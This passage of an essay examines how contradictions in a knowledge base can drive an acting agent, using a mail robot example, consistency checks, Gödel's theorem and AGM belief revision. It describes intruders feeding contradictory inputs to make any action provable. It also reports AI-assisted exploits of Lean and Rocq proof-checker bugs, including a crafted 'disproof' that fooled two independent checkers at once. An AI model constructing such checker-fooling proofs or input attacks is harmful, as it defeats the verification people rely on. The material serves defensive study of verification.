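The second half is harder to assess. If both of the robot's reports are about the same door at the same time, one of them must be false. But in the electric lock example, either report alone, true or false, would have left the power on. Matthíasson could answer that whenever the robot cuts the power for no good reason, the proof still contains something false, such as Locked. This is plausible, but an engineer who tested the robot with each report separately would not have found the problem. The example also supports Turing's first objection, since the proof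 goes through Occupied and Locked and never contains the sentence Open ∧ ¬Open. An instruction to draw no conclusions from a contradiction would not obviously apply to this proof.

Vanrie (2024), in *Not a difference of opinion*, instead reads Wittgenstein as asking what Turing means, not disputing that bridges would fall. On this reading, Wittgenstein shows that Turing wavers between an empirical prediction and an observation about logic. The two can be separated in the robot's case. Its knowledge base entails Should(cut_power) as a matter of logic, but predicting whether the robot will cut the power requires knowing its program's search strategy and time limit.

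Wittgenstein also held that a hidden contradiction does not spoil what people did before they found it, which seems right about the robot's past deliveries. But a person who discovers a contradiction typically hesitates, and Wittgenstein relies on this when he says that people given a contradiction don't know what to do. Under the act rule, however, the robot performs the action as soon as it has the proof, even if the proof is the first sign that anything was wrong.

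His claim that a contradiction is no more likely than anything else to cause trouble is also about accidents. It fails if someone chooses the robot's inputs to cause trouble. An intruder who can store any sentence does not need a contradiction, since storing Should(cut_power) is enough, even on a robot with definite clauses. But suppose a filter accepts only reports of Open and ¬Open from the door log, and nothing in the knowledge base connects doors with the power supply. As long as the knowledge base stays consistent, no report about a door can make Should(cut_power) provable. With a complete classical prover, though, an intruder who controls the log can make it provable just by contradicting the camera. The intruder cannot choose which action the robot performs, because every action becomes provable and the robot performs the first one it queries.

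### Minds that tolerate contradictions

In *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*, Minsky (1974) writes that consistency is neither necessary nor even desirable in a developing intelligent system, because no one is ever completely consistent. He says the important thing is how a mind handles conflict and avoids suspected inconsistencies. He tells of a famous mathematician who, when told that one more logical step would lead his proof into a paradox, answered that he would not take that step.

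Minsky complained that nobody can tell a logical system to disregard a conclusion. New axioms never remove conclusions, so an axiom saying that one is irrelevant leaves it in place. In his example, a program that treats "near" as transitive without limit reaches the absurdity that Bar-Hillel saw in treating "at" as transitive, whereas a person stops after a few steps. Minsky wanted programs to store knowledge together with advice about when to use it.

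Minsky was probably right about people, but his argument does not show that a robot with an act rule can safely leave contradictions alone. The mathematician had a warning and the judgment to stop, and the act rule provides neither, so the argument is better taken as a criticism of the act rule. Set of support does a little of what Minsky wanted, because it makes the prover skip certain deductions, but its designer meant it to save time, and it assumes that the premises are consistent.

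Minsky also discusses a robot that has to cross a road. It can rarely prove that no car is coming. In PLANNER, a programming language of the time, it could instead try for a limited time to prove that a car is coming, and cross if the attempt failed. An inconsistent knowledge base would have the opposite effect on this robot and keep it on the pavement, because a complete classical prover with enough time would prove that a car is coming even on an empty road. A short search makes an agent with an act rule more cautious, but it makes this robot bolder. An intruder could use a contradiction to keep the robot from ever crossing. The same risk applies to an agent that follows Minsky's advice and turns aside whenever it suspects an inconsistency.

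Some philosophers reject explosion, arguing that nearly everyone has inconsistent beliefs and that it would be absurd if this gave people reason to believe that the moon is made of cheese. They also point out that physicists did not infer everything from Niels Bohr's account of the atom, although it was inconsistent. Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, replies that one can accept explosion and still explain why the physicists did not draw those inferences.

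To infer something properly, a person must at least implicitly grasp the form of the argument. Someone who used a contradiction to infer that the moon is made of cheese could therefore realize that the argument would have worked equally well for any other conclusion. The resulting belief would be irrational, and also unsafe in the philosophers' sense that the same method could easily have produced a false belief. Sgaravatti concludes that if inconsistent beliefs provide reasons to believe everything, those reasons are inert, because any attempt to use them fails, but prefers to deny that such reasons exist. A more modest principle would be that people have some reason to believe whatever follows from a consistent part of their beliefs.

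The robot's conclusion that it should cut the power is unsafe in this sense, since the same method would prove ¬Should(cut_power). But the explanation of why people refrain does not apply to the robot. Its prover applies rules to the form of the premises and does not check whether they bear on the truth of the conclusion. Since the act rule requires only that the prover has found a proof, the robot can act on reasons that would not move a person.

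Sgaravatti allows one exception for people. If the reasoning is very complex, someone may exploit an inconsistency without noticing it or being careless. Philosophers who judge rationality from the thinker's own point of view may then say that the person has a reason for the conclusion. A machine that applies its act rule mechanically is always in this position, however short the proof. Someone who chooses what a careful person is told can put them in this position too, by spreading the contradiction over enough harmless-looking statements.

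## Checking for consistency before acting

An engineer can keep classical logic and the act rule and add a step between proof and action. Before the robot moves, a separate program searches the knowledge base for a contradiction. The act rule then becomes:

If the knowledge base proves Should(a), and the search finds no contradiction in the knowledge base, perform a.

For the mail robot, the search ends after one step, because Open and ¬Open yield the empty clause. The robot then doesn't enter, wait or cut the power. It still has to do something, so its program needs a fallback that bypasses the act rule, such as stopping and calling the engineer. The robot can't choose the fallback by proof, because an inconsistent knowledge base supports every fallback equally.

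Demanding a proof of Safe(a) failed because an inconsistent knowledge base proves that sentence too. The consistency check avoids this problem because it is a calculation about the stored sentences, whereas Safe(cut_power) is a conclusion drawn from them. Explosion lets the robot prove more, but it does not stop a search program from reaching the empty clause.

A robot that receives reports all day does not have to recheck its whole knowledge base each time. If the knowledge base was consistent before a new sentence S arrived, S makes it inconsistent only if the old sentences prove ¬S. The robot can therefore use the set-of-support strategy and search only from S. The old sentences are consistent, so this strategy is complete and will find a contradiction if S has caused one. This guarantee depends on the earlier consistency check having been correct.

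### Languages in which the check always finishes

In propositional logic, which treats a sentence like Open as a single letter without inner structure, a program can always determine whether a knowledge base is consistent. It lists every way of making the letters true or false and looks for a row in which all the stored sentences are true. The robot's four letters (Open and the three Should sentences) give 16 rows. Every row makes either the camera's report or the log's report false, so the knowledge base is inconsistent. If some row had made all the stored sentences true, it would have proved the knowledge base consistent, because sound rules never derive a contradiction from true sentences.

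Each additional letter doubles the table, and 300 letters give about 2 × 10^90 rows. Better methods skip most rows, but Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete. A program can quickly verify a suitable row once it has one, and every problem with quickly verifiable solutions can be translated into this one. A method that was fast on every knowledge base would therefore also be fast at timetabling, route planning and thousands of other problems.

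Modern solvers can check many very large knowledge bases for consistency, but they fail on some small ones. Suppose the robot's sentences imply that 21 parcels are in 20 lockers, with at most one parcel in each. A person can see the contradiction by counting, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution refutation of such a set of sentences grows exponentially with the number of lockers. A resolution prover with a time limit could miss the contradiction and let the robot act.

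An engineer can avoid this by restricting the language. Definite clauses are always consistent, so they need no check. If no clause has more than two parts, there are fast methods for checking consistency. The robot's two reports and two original rules all meet this condition. The rule about the electric lock does not, because "if the room is occupied and the door is locked, cut the power" becomes a clause with three parts.

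### Languages in which it may not

First-order logic adds variables and the words "all" and "some", so that one sentence can cover every door in the building. If there is a contradiction, a fair search will eventually find it, because a proof is finite and the program can go through all the proofs in order of length. If there is none, the search may never end. Consider two rules about numbered parcels:

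- Parcel(p1)
- Parcel(x) → Parcel(next(x))

An unrestricted resolution prover derives that next(p1) is a parcel, then that next(next(p1)) is, and so on forever. Both sentences are definite clauses, so they are consistent, but the prover cannot detect this.

A second program could run alongside the prover and look for a small world in which the sentences are true. Here it would find one with a single parcel that is its own successor. If the engineer then added that every parcel comes before its successor, that "before" is transitive, and that nothing comes before itself, the sentences would still be consistent, since the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on satisfy them. But no finite world would satisfy them, so neither program would ever stop.

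Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every finite set of first-order sentences, whether the set is consistent. For any program, one can write a finite set of first-order sentences that describes its run, and add a sentence stating that it never halts. The resulting set is inconsistent exactly if the program halts. A perfect consistency checker could therefore decide which programs halt, which Turing had shown no program can do.

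If the robot only has to reason about a fixed list of things, the engineer can ensure that the consistency check will finish, at least in principle, by writing each rule out for every case. In a building with 40 rooms, a rule that relates three rooms becomes 64,000 propositional sentences.

### Why an agent cannot certify itself

Proving once that its knowledge base is consistent would spare the robot a search before every action, but Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof within any consistent knowledge base that contains enough arithmetic (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). Such a knowledge base can still express the claim that it is consistent. Once sentences and proofs are assigned numbers, "no proof from these premises ends in 0 = 1" becomes a statement about numbers.

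The argument uses a sentence G that is equivalent, within the system, to "G has no proof in this system".

1. If the system proved G, it could also verify that proof by calculation and so prove "G has a proof", which amounts to ¬G. It would then be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, it does not prove G.
2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough to carry out inside the system, which therefore proves "if this system is consistent, then G".
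3. If the system also proved "this system is consistent", modus ponens would give G.
4. By step 1, a system that proves G is inconsistent.

Detlefsen (1998), in *Gödel's theorems*, identifies step 2 as the essential part of the proof.

An inconsistent system can prove its own consistency by explosion in a few lines. An agent therefore can't rely on a proof of consistency derived from its own knowledge base. If the knowledge base contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to apply, such a proof shows that the knowledge base is inconsistent.

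The theorem limits what a system can prove about itself. Another program can still check the system, and a stronger theory can still prove it consistent. The theorem also does not apply to the four sentences about the door, which contain no arithmetic. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of ordinary arithmetic in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond that arithmetic. Set theory proves the same result by constructing the natural numbers and showing that the axioms are true of them. A small proof of this kind shows that the parcel rules are consistent, because the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on satisfy them.

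A consistency proof is only as reliable as the stronger theory used to prove it. If that theory is itself inconsistent, it proves that everything is consistent, and it has more assumptions that could be wrong. This is a serious objection for a philosopher who doubts arithmetic, but it matters less to an engineer, who rarely doubts arithmetic and has good reason to doubt three thousand handwritten rules about doors. If the engineer can prove that those rules are all true in some mathematical structure, then trusting that they are consistent only requires trusting mathematics that people have used for a century.

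For a working robot, the bigger limitation is that a consistency proof covers a fixed set of sentences. Each new camera report changes the set, so the earlier proof no longer applies.

### What a search of limited depth rules out

In practice, the robot has to stop searching for a contradiction and act. Whether a search that found none protects the robot depends on how long the search was compared with the proofs the robot acts on.

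Let c be the number of lines in the shortest proof from the knowledge base that contains both some sentence P and its negation. Two more lines then prove that any action is advisable:

- line c + 1: P ∨ Should(a) (disjunction introduction)
- line c + 2: Should(a) (disjunctive syllogism)

For the two reports about the door, c is 2, and these are the last two lines of the four-line proof. In general, if the robot can find a contradiction, it can find a proof of every action by searching only slightly further. A search for contradictions that is much shallower than the search for actions is therefore nearly useless.

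The relation also holds in the other direction. Suppose Should(cut_power) has a proof of L lines from a knowledge base that does not mention cutting the power, and treat each Should sentence as a single letter. If we replace Should(cut_power) with Open ∧ ¬Open throughout the proof, the premises stay the same, because none of them contains Should(cut_power), and each step still follows by the same rule. The last line is now Open ∧ ¬Open, and two more lines split it into Open and ¬Open, so c is at most L + 2.

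Suppose a program has gone through every proof of up to N lines without finding a contradiction. Then c is greater than N, and no action that the knowledge base does not mention has a proof of N − 2 lines or fewer. If the robot acts only on proofs of up to 18 lines, a clean search of all proofs up to 20 lines guarantees that it will not perform an arbitrary action by explosion. (With resolution, the two searches can have the same limit, because a refutation that ignores the query already counts as a proof of every query.)

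This guarantee holds only for actions that no stored sentence mentions. In the electric lock example, suppose the camera reports Open and the log now reports Sealed instead of ¬Open. With Sealed → Locked as the second rule, the engineer's three rules still prove Should(cut_power) in nine lines. Suppose Sealed also implies ¬Open, but only through a chain of 20 other rules about latches, bolts and contacts. Any proof of a contradiction has to use all 20 rules and both reports, so its premises alone take 22 lines. The 20-line check finds no contradiction, and the robot cuts the power.

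A deeper search would catch this, but it would take much more computation. With ten possible continuations at each line, there are up to 10^20 sequences of 20 lines, and each additional line multiplies the number by ten. Real provers discard most of these sequences, but the number left to check still grows quickly with length.

The guarantee can also lapse without any new information, because conclusions stored while answering other questions shorten later proofs, including proofs by explosion. The check therefore has to cover everything in the store at the moment of action, including these conclusions. Both limits are better set in steps than in seconds, because a busy processor might complete fewer steps of the check than usual in the time allowed, then complete the usual number in the search for actions a moment later.

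### Finding the sentences at fault

SUMO, a general-purpose description of the world in logical form, has about 80,000 handwritten statements. Learning only that a knowledge base of that size contains a contradiction would help very little. It is more informative to find a minimal inconsistent subset, which is an inconsistent set of stored sentences that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. For the mail robot, this subset contains only Open and ¬Open, not the engineer's rules.

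A program can find such a subset by trying to leave out each sentence in turn. Suppose a robot has stored these four:

1. The front door or the back door is open.
2. If the back door is open, the alarm is on.
3. The back door is not open.
4. If the front door is open, so is the back door.

The program first leaves out sentence 1. The others could all be true with both doors closed, so it puts sentence 1 back. It then leaves out sentence 2. The rest are still inconsistent, so sentence 2 stays out. Without sentence 3, sentences 1 and 4 could both be true with both doors open, so sentence 3 goes back in. Without sentence 4, sentences 1 and 3 could both be true with only the front door open, so sentence 4 goes back in too. After four consistency checks, the program is left with sentences 1, 3 and 4.

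At least one of these three sentences is false, but the subset does not show which. Belief revision deals with whether to give up one of them, and which. The knowledge base may also contain other minimal inconsistent subsets that share no sentence with this one, so the engineer has to run the check again after each repair. In first-order logic, any of the individual checks might run forever. A program with a time limit has to keep a sentence whenever it cannot show in time that the rest are inconsistent, so the resulting set may be larger than necessary.

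The example also shows a risk in checking a knowledge base in parts. Any two of sentences 1, 3 and 4 are consistent, so a program that compared stored sentences in pairs would miss the contradiction among the three. A contradiction in any part makes the whole knowledge base inconsistent, but the whole can still be inconsistent when each part checked is consistent.

Searching parts of a knowledge base can still be worthwhile because a prover gets much further with fifty sentences than with fifty thousand. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases* (2017), Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues choose subsets that are more likely to reveal a contradiction. Their tool picks certain function and predicate symbols, gathers sentences centered on them, and gives each subset to a theorem prover. This helps because two sentences that contradict each other about locks, for example,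 will probably both use the symbol for "lock". The tool found contradictions in several large collections of axioms. The researchers then extracted the sentences involved, called inconsistent cores, and used a partly automated analysis to help pinpoint the axioms that seemed to be at fault.

### A commercial check that returns IMPOSSIBLE

Amazon Web Services sells a consistency check for companies that use language models, a feature of its Bedrock service called Automated Reasoning checks. A company uploads a document such as its leave policy, and the service turns it into logical rules. When a chatbot answers an employee's question, the service also translates the question and answer into logic and compares them with the rules.

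In AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, a result of VALID means the rules prove the claim and cannot disprove it, and INVALID means the claim contradicts the rules. IMPOSSIBLE means the service cannot evaluate the claim, which can happen if the premises conflict with each other or the policy conflicts with itself. The documentation's example is a policy with the rules "All employees get vacation days" and "No employees get vacation days". Without a separate outcome for such conflicts, a classical prover could prove any claim about an employee's entitlements, as well as its negation.

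In classical logic these two rules are consistent, because both are true of a company that has no employees. They produce a contradiction only when the knowledge base also implies that somebody is an employee, for example because a question begins "I work here". A program that checks only the general rules will therefore miss some conflicts, so it has to check the rules together with the facts of each case. In the documentation's other example, the question itself contains the conflict, because someone asking about benefits claims to be both a full-time and a part-time employee.

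According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service works only in "detect mode". It reports its findings but does not enforce them, and the customer's program decides whether to show the answer, rewrite it or ask for clarification. The service returns TOO_COMPLEX for input that it cannot process within its time limits, much like a bounded search that runs out of steps. A program that blocked only INVALID answers would let through the IMPOSSIBLE and TOO_COMPLEX ones, which is the mistake that the amended act rule is supposed to prevent.

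A policy can also pass the check because the translation into logic has lost the conflict. AWS uses language models to translate, and warns that documents with contradictory statements may not convert cleanly. If one sentence became Open and its denial became Closed, with no rule connecting the two, the translation would be consistent even though the document contradicts itself. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013) made this objection in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies* to earlier work that translated SUMO and a similar project, Cyc, into simpler logics. They argued that showing a translation is consistent does not make it ready for use, because there may be no guarantee that it is faithful to the original.

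### Contradictions in the proof checker

All these checks look for contradictions among the premises and assume that the program applies its rules correctly. An agent that accepts proofs from other people or programs, like McCarthy and Hayes's Missouri program, depends heavily on this assumption. If its proof checker accepts an invalid step because of a bug, someone can get the agent to accept a "proof" of Should(cut_power) even if the knowledge base is consistent and all its sentences are true.

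Evidence about such bugs comes from proof assistants, programs in which mathematicians and software engineers write proofs for a computer to check. In two of the best known, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean, a relatively small part of the program called the kernel makes the final check of every proof. Their logics include a sentence called False, which is never true and from which everything follows. A kernel that accepts a proof of False without any contradictory premises will accept a proof of anything.

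In March 2026 a researcher working with Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, found seven proofs of False in Rocq. The same search found none in Lean's official kernel. But that search was also limited in depth, and within months other people using newer models found bugs in Lean.

The Lean developers fixed one of these bugs on July 22, after Patrick Hulin discovered it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026). Only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could use the bug, and such a program already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

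Three days later Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Lean accepted the invalid disproof because its kernel failed to check part of it. According to the developers' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on July 28 and reported the bug, and the developers posted a fix within an hour. This bug was more serious, and Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warns that it could be exploited even when using comparator.

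The postmortem calls it an implementation bug, not a hole in the theory behind Lean. The distinction matters to anyone who relies on a consistency proof in a stronger theory. Lean's logic has such a proof, relative to standard set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. The proof was still valid in July, but it covers only the logic, and the program that accepted the disproof did not fully implement that logic.

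### Why independent checkers can fail together

The usual safeguard is to run the same proof through several checkers written by different people, so that an invalid proof succeeds only if every checker accepts it. This is very effective against accidents, because an honest but mistaken proof will hardly ever trigger unrelated bugs in two checkers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives this reason for trusting the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the Claude model and announced in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for anyone to read, so people have to rely on the checkers.

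The argument is weaker if a person or program is looking for a proof that every checker will accept. The invalid Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda didn't have Lean's bug but had an unrelated one, and the proof was built so that the old nanoda wrongly accepted the part Lean failed to check. The person or model constructing such a proof needs only one bug in each checker and a way to combine them, so the probability that both bugs would affect an ordinary proof is irrelevant.

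Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and nanoda's maintainers had fixed it, a week before the report about Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. If it had, a public bug report about one checker helped to defeat both, even though they were independent programs.

Checkers can also share a bug because they share a design or a component. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the official kernel because it had copied that part of the kernel. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) reports that old versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, could make Lean produce incorrect results. Kernels that do not depend on GMP would catch these errors, but two kernels that used the same old version could both make them.

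Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from August 10, lists a second kernel bug that affected users of comparator. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reviews three further ways to prove False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found using the company's internal models. In one case, nanoda rejected both of the invalid proofs that an OpenAI agent constructed. In another, nanoda accepted the invalid proof, but lean4lean probably did not have the bug and so would probably have rejected it. Since the current nanoda would have caught the Collatz disproof that lean4lean missed, using up-to-date versions of both checkers is better than using either alone.

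Lean's developers now recommend using several checkers on any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean comes with five kernels, two of them formally verified and one partially verified. A tool called comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox, confirms that it proves the intended statement using only permitted axioms, and can then pass it to several kernels. A bug could still affect all the kernels, and there could be faults in comparator, the sandbox, Lean's logic or the way somebody wrote the statement.

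For an agent with an act rule, the permitted axioms would include its knowledge base, so even this procedure would not catch contradictory premises.

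## Belief revision: giving up beliefs to restore consistency

A consistency check can show the mail robot that Open and ¬Open contradict each other, but not which to give up. Belief revision is the study of how an agent should make that choice. The standard theory, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in 1985 in *On the logic of theory change*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes. Legislators have a similar problem, since repealing a provision has no effect if the remaining provisions still imply it.

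The basic form of the theory covers a consistent agent that receives one new sentence. Suppose the robot has stored the camera's report and the engineer's two rules but has not yet received the door log's report.

### Expansion, contraction and revision

AGM represents an agent's beliefs by a belief set K that contains all its logical consequences. If Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from A, then K = Cn(K). No robot can store such a set, because it is infinite. The philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as everything the agent is committed to believing, whether or not the agent has worked it out.

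A belief set can change in three ways:

- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and whatever then follows, and removes nothing: K + p = Cn(K ∪ {p}).
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, adds nothing and removes enough that the remaining beliefs no longer imply p.
- **Revision**, K ∗ p, adds p and removes enough to keep the result consistent.

Now the log reports ¬Open. If the robot expanded its belief set, it would believe every sentence, including Should(cut_power). To revise instead, it can follow a recipe known as the Levi identity:

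K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Here p is ¬Open, so the robot first contracts by Open and then adds ¬Open. Between these steps it has no belief about whether the door is open, and it never believes both reports at once.

Contraction is the hard part. To contract K by p, AGM starts from the remainders, the subsets of K that do not imply p but would if any other sentence of K were added. A selection function picks the best remainders, and the agent keeps the sentences shared by all the selected ones. This construction, called partial meet contraction, was the main innovation of the 1985 paper.

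The most disputed postulate for contraction is Recovery, K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p, which requires that an agent who gives up p and then adds it again gets all its old beliefs back. Suppose someone believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. If they give up the belief that he is a criminal, they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later they learn that George is a shoplifter, which implies that he is a criminal, so by Recovery they must again believe that he is a mass murderer. This is a serious objection to the theory of contraction, but it matters less for a robot that contracts only to revise, because the robot then adds the negation of what it removed.

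### The revision postulates

AGM lists conditions, called postulates, that any rational method of revision should meet, rather than prescribing a single method. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the postulates as follows.

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K∗p = Cn(K∗p) | The revised set contains all its own consequences. |
| Success | p ∈ K∗p | The agent believes the new sentence afterwards. |
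| Inclusion | K∗p ⊆ K+p | Revision adds nothing that expansion would not add. |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K∗p = K+p | If the new sentence does not contradict K, the agent adds it and gives up nothing. |
| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K∗p | The result is consistent unless the new sentence is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If p ↔ q is a logical truth, then K∗p = K∗q | The wording of the new sentence makes no difference. |
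| Superexpansion | K∗(p∧q) ⊆ (K∗p)+q | Revising by "p and q" gives nothing beyond revising by p and then adding q. |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K∗p, then (K∗p)+q ⊆ K∗(p∧q) | If q is compatible with the result of revising by p, revising by "p and q" gives everything that revising by p and then adding q would give. |

A revision method satisfies the first six postulates exactly when one can build it from a partial meet contraction using the Levi identity. Hans Rott found a more intuitive condition that is equivalent to the last two postulates, given the first six. Revising by "p or q" must always give the result of revising by p, the result of revising by q, or the beliefs those two results have in common.

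For an agent with an act rule, Consistency is the postulate that matters most. It keeps the revised beliefs consistent however badly the new sentence conflicts with the old ones, unless the new sentence contradicts itself. Success then forces the agent to accept that sentence and everything that follows from it. The robot can therefore safely accept Open and then ¬Open, but if its program joined the two reports into the single input Open ∧ ¬Open, it would believe every sentence. An engineer has to test each input for consistency before the revision starts.

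### Which beliefs go first

Gärdenfors proposed that an agent should choose which beliefs to give up by their epistemic entrenchment, a ranking of how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation. For example, a law of nature should usually outrank a single observation because it explains more.

If p implies q, the ranking must place q at least as high as p, because an agent cannot give up q and keep p. The conjunction "p and q" has the same rank as its lower-ranked part. Sentences that the agent does not believe rank lowest, and only logical truths can rank highest. When the agent contracts by p, it keeps a belief q only if "p or q" ranks strictly higher than p. Since "p or q" means the same as "if p is false, then q", this condition in effect tests whether the agent would still have grounds for q without p.

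With the plain reports, this ranking cannot settle the dispute between the camera and the log. Success requires the robot to accept ¬Open because it arrived last, however poor the log is. The engineer can get around this by storing each report with a condition. Before the log reports, the robot then has its two original rules and these sentences:

- CameraRight (the camera is right this time)
- CameraRight → Open (the camera's report)
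- LogRight (the log is right this time)

The new sentence is LogRight → ¬Open. The robot can accept this safely, since it specifies only what follows if the log is right. But the robot's old beliefs imply LogRight ∧ Open, which is the negation of the new sentence, so it must give up a belief. If the rules and the camera's report rank high, it must choose between giving up CameraRight and giving up LogRight.

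If LogRight ranks above CameraRight, the robot gives up CameraRight. It concludes ¬Open and then Should(wait). If CameraRight ranks higher, the robot gives up LogRight, still believes Open, and concludes Should(enter).

Suppose the door is closed and the camera misread it because of glare on the lens. The robot waits under the first ranking but walks into the door under the second, even though its beliefs are consistent and it has met every AGM postulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that belief revision theory focuses on consistency rather than truth, and contrasts it with learning theory, which studies what methods of inquiry lead to true beliefs. The second robot is still much better off than one that never revised, because it has made one mistake about a door and leaves the power on.

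An engineer who wants the first result needs to know which instrument is more reliable. In their survey *From Doyle to AGM*, Almeida and Casals (2026) observe that the theory requires such rankings but gives little guidance on how to get them from users, data or experts. They also report the objection that a fixed ranking may misrepresent importance that depends on context. For example, the camera might deserve more trust than the log by day and less at night.

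### What the postulates permit

Neither ranking led the robot to cut the power, but the postulates do not rule this out. Return to the plain reports. Because K contains Open and all its consequences, it also contains these two sentences:

- Open ∨ Should(cut_power)
- Open ∨ ¬Should(cut_power)

Together they imply Open, so a contraction by Open must drop at least one of them. If it drops only the second, the robot can prove Should(cut_power) once it adds ¬Open, just as it could when the stored "or" sentence remained after a camera report was deleted.

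This is most extreme when the selection function always picks a single remainder. For every sentence q, that remainder keeps exactly one of Open ∨ q and Open ∨ ¬q. After the revision, the robot therefore believes either q or ¬q for every q, mostly without evidence. Such a method can satisfy all eight postulates. Inclusion excludes nothing when the new sentence contradicts K, because expansion then yields the whole language.

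The opposite extreme is to give up all old beliefs whenever the new sentence contradicts any of them, so that K ∗ p is Cn({p}). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, this also satisfies the postulates. The robot would believe ¬Open, but it would lose the engineer's rule about what to do when a door is closed.

In 1999, Rohit Parikh proposed a postulate that limits both problems by confining the change to beliefs connected to the new sentence through shared letters. Under this postulate, a report about the door could not create an opinion about the power supply or erase what the robot knows about the boiler. The postulate would not protect the engineer's two rules, because they mention the door.

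### An agent that is already inconsistent

AGM is least helpful to an agent that has already accepted a contradiction, although such an agent needs it most. Every inconsistent belief set contains every sentence of the language, so there is only one such set. A robot with contradictory reports about a door therefore has the same belief set as one with contradictory reports about a boiler. The set does not show which sentences came from a sensor and which came from explosion. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, states the postulates only for agents whose beliefs are consistent at the start.

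One can still apply partial meet revision to the whole language, and the result will be consistent if the new sentence is. But if the two robots used the same method, they would adopt the same beliefs after revising by the same sentence, regardless of what either had learned before.

Sven Ove Hansson and others avoid this by working with belief bases, which contain only the beliefs that the agent holds in their own right, not everything that follows from them. The mail robot's knowledge base is a belief base. Its four sentences imply every sentence, but the robot has stored only those four, and they differ from the four stored by the robot with the boiler problem.

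Hansson's operation for repairing such a base is consolidation. The robot contracts by falsum, written ⊥, a sentence that stands for any contradiction:

A! = A ÷ ⊥

To do this, it looks for the largest possible consistent subsets of the base, also called repairs. The door example has two:

- Open, Open → Should(enter), ¬Open → Should(wait)
- ¬Open, Open → Should(enter), ¬Open → Should(wait)

The robot enters if the selection function picks the first and waits if it picks the second. If the function picks both, the robot keeps only what they share, the two rules. It can then prove Should(enter) ∨ Should(wait) but neither disjunct, so it needs its fallback. It cannot prove Should(cut_power) in any of these cases. A later section discusses agents that use all repairs at once.

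Kernel contraction reaches a similar result by having the agent find every minimal inconsistent subset and remove at least one sentence from each. The agent may remove more than necessary. If two of these subsets share a sentence, removing that one would be enough to resolve both, but the method also allows the agent to remove a different sentence from each.

With a belief base, the robot can also revise by adding the new sentence first and contracting afterwards. This order doesn't work for belief sets, because adding the sentence may produce the whole language. But the base may be inconsistent between the two steps, so the engineer has to switch off the act rule until the revision is finished.

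Revision guarantees a consistent base that contains the new sentence, even if the old base was inconsistent, provided that the old base is finite, the new sentence is not itself contradictory, every consistency test gives the right answer, and the act rule is off during the revision. If neither the old base nor the new sentence mentions cutting the power, the robot also cannot prove Should(cut_power) from the revised base. This follows from Craig's theorem, since the revised base contains only old sentences and the new one.

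The last part of the guarantee does not cover actions that the rules do mention. In the room with the electric lock, the robot should cut the power if someone is locked in. Suppose the robot believed Open, derived Occupied from it, and stored Occupied in its base to save time. It then reads ¬Open in the log and accepts it. It removes Open but keeps Occupied, which does not contradict anything. From ¬Open it derives Locked, and from Occupied and Locked it derives Should(cut_power). Its base is consistent, but it cuts the power because of Occupied, whose only support was the belief it removed.

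If the robot had stored only what it was told, giving up Open would also have removed Occupied. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, belief bases reflect the idea that merely derived beliefs are not worth keeping for their own sake. A robot that also stores its conclusions has to record what they depend on, which is what truth maintenance does.

### Refusing new information

Success, which requires an agent to accept all new information, is the most controversial of the basic postulates. A person told that the moon has vanished would usually doubt the report, and it seems reasonable for a robot to do something similar. Success is also a security risk. An intruder who controls the door log can no longer use a contradiction to make every action provable, but can still decide what the robot believes about any door by making the last report about it.

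Hansson's semi-revision gives the new sentence no special status. The robot adds it to the base and then consolidates, so the new report may be the one that goes:

A ? p = (A ∪ {p})!

Makinson's screened revision instead protects a core of beliefs. The agent rejects any input that contradicts the core, and when it accepts an input, it gives up only beliefs outside the core. An engineer could put ¬Should(cut_power) in the core, and the robot would never cut the power while its beliefs were consistent. It would also refuse to cut the power when a maintenance worker had a good reason to ask.

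In credibility-limited revision, the agent accepts only sentences that it considers credible. In selective revision, it may accept part of an input. If someone typed "the door is closed and you should cut the power", the robot could accept the first half and ignore the second.

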